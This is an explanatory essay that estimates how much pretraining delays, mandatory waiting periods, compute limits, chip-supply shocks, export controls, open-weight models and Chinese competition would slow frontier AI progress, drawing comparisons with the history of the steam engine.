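Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model as a precaution. In an announcement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said that the company had moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that no incident prompted this. The delay was mainly meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,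 reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He says current models do show what can go wrong, and another year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. If he is right, the value of a pause depends on how much safety work people do during it. A six-week delay that led to better security could be worthwhile even if it postponed powerful AI by very little.

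### How six weeks became two or three days

Delaying a single training run may postpone advances in AI by very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI speeds up AI research as it improves. In the model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

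The result comes mainly from the assumption that research does not stop. While the run is on hold, Anthropic's staff and their agents can keep looking for better training methods and improving existing models through reinforcement learning. The run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November. By the rule above, stopping only about 6% of progress for 42 days would cause a delay of two and a half days.

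That share is the estimate's most debatable input. If new models depend heavily on large pretraining runs, it should be higher, and the true delay could be closer to six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The medians also come from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The estimate covers only the delayed run, but Roger Dearnaley notes in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If that slowed its research by even 2% for a year, it would add about a week of delay, more than the delayed run does in the model.

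The AI Futures Project wants a much longer pause, so it has a reason to find a short one inadequate. But its model predicts larger effects from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use each new AI model for research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

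| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
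| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A 14-day wait can cause a 37-day delay because it applies to every new model and so slows research for as long as it is in force. Suppose AI doubled the speed of research every four months. Researchers who always used models two weeks out of date would work about 8% more slowly, which would add about 30 days to a year's research. Using models 60 days out of date would add about 150 days. These rough figures are close to the modelled ones, partly by luck, since the calculation behind the modelled figures is far more detailed. They show why feedback makes a repeated wait cause a longer delay than a single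 stop of the same length.

The delay would still be much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

A limit can also store up progress for later. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they can monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. When the limit ended, companies could apply them all at once and return to something close to the original trend. Spies or rivals might also get hold of the methods in the meantime. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that pretraining loss does not depend on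 reinforcement learning, so developers could keep advancing that stage under the limit.

Such a pause can still be useful even if progress later catches up, because researchers who use the extra months to learn how to monitor AI keep that knowledge when progress resumes. But catching up means the delay measured during a pause can be much longer than the delay that remains a year later.

### Few laboratories and shared suppliers

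Steam had no centre that an accident or a government could easily shut down. Boulton and Watt were the most famous engine-builders, but they built only about a fifth of the roughly 2,500 engines that Britain acquired in the eighteenth century. By contrast, the most advanced AI comes from a handful of companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the model of independent teams, losing one of three equal teams causes a delay fifteen times as long as losing one of ten.

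Those companies also share suppliers. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including many that competing firms design. Watt's engines once had a similar weakness, because John Wilkinson's ironworks bored nearly all their large cylinders. When that arrangement broke down in 1795, Boulton and Watt opened their own foundry within about a year. But a new factory for advanced chips takes several years to build, so a war or an earthquake in Taiwan could hold back every leading AI company at once.

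Even then, chips already in data centres would go on working, so AI would not stop as a steam engine does when it runs out of coal. Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and deliveries stop for six months. At the end of that time, developers would have about 29% fewer chips than they expected, but as many as they had at the start. They could still train models and look for more efficient methods. The interruption would become serious if it lasted for years and chips began to wear out.

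Governments can act faster than suppliers can fail, and they have already done so. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. No British government restricted steam engines in this way, though Boulton and Watt seem to have wanted a ban on high-pressure engines in 1804.

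Blocking a model's release does not by itself stop research, however, because the company can still use the model to design the next one. An engine-builder, by contrast, had little use for engines he could not sell. A ban on sales would reduce an AI company's income, which might slow its research later. To delay progress directly, a government would have to restrict what companies train and how they use their own models, which is much harder to check.

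*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It adds that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and asks the American government to help develop them. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require American companies to slow down, with little preparation. Both could be right, because ordering a few domestic companies to stop is far easier than verifying that foreign ones have stopped.

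### Copies, money and open models

AI is harder to destroy than a machine. Replacing the boiler that burst at Greenwich took iron and skilled work. A trained model is a file, and a company can keep copies in several places. If a data centre burns down, the owner loses expensive chips but can run the same model elsewhere within hours, provided it has the computing capacity.

Knowledge of how to train the best models is harder to copy, because companies keep it secret. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report are evidence that such knowledge would help rivals and that some of them lack it. If a leading company collapsed, some of its methods might be lost for a time, but its researchers would probably join competitors and bring much of what they know.

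Money also makes long interruptions less likely. Watt waited years for a rich partner to back his condenser, while the OpenAI researchers who use AI most go through as much as $23,000 worth in a day, according to Udinmwen. A company with such funding can survive a pause of a few weeks or repeat a failed training run. But the funding depends on investors' shared expectations, so a disaster that made them expect strict new laws could cut funding to every AI company at once. American utilities similarly lost interest in nuclear power when costs rose and demand slowed.

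Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify them. Nobody can reliably recall these open-weight models after release. They also have powerful supporters. The AI Daily Brief describes an open letter, led by Nvidia and Microsoft and also signed by OpenAI, that urged the American government to protect open-source AI. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. If every leading company closed tomorrow, other people could keep using and improving the open-weight models, though few of them could pay for the next large training run.

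Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and China also limits what an American pause could achieve. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all American companies stopped and Chinese ones kept up their pace, the most advanced AI would therefore be delayed by at most about a year, however long the pause lasted. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers have been keeping up partly by learning from American models. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, and so considers an agreement with China probably necessary.
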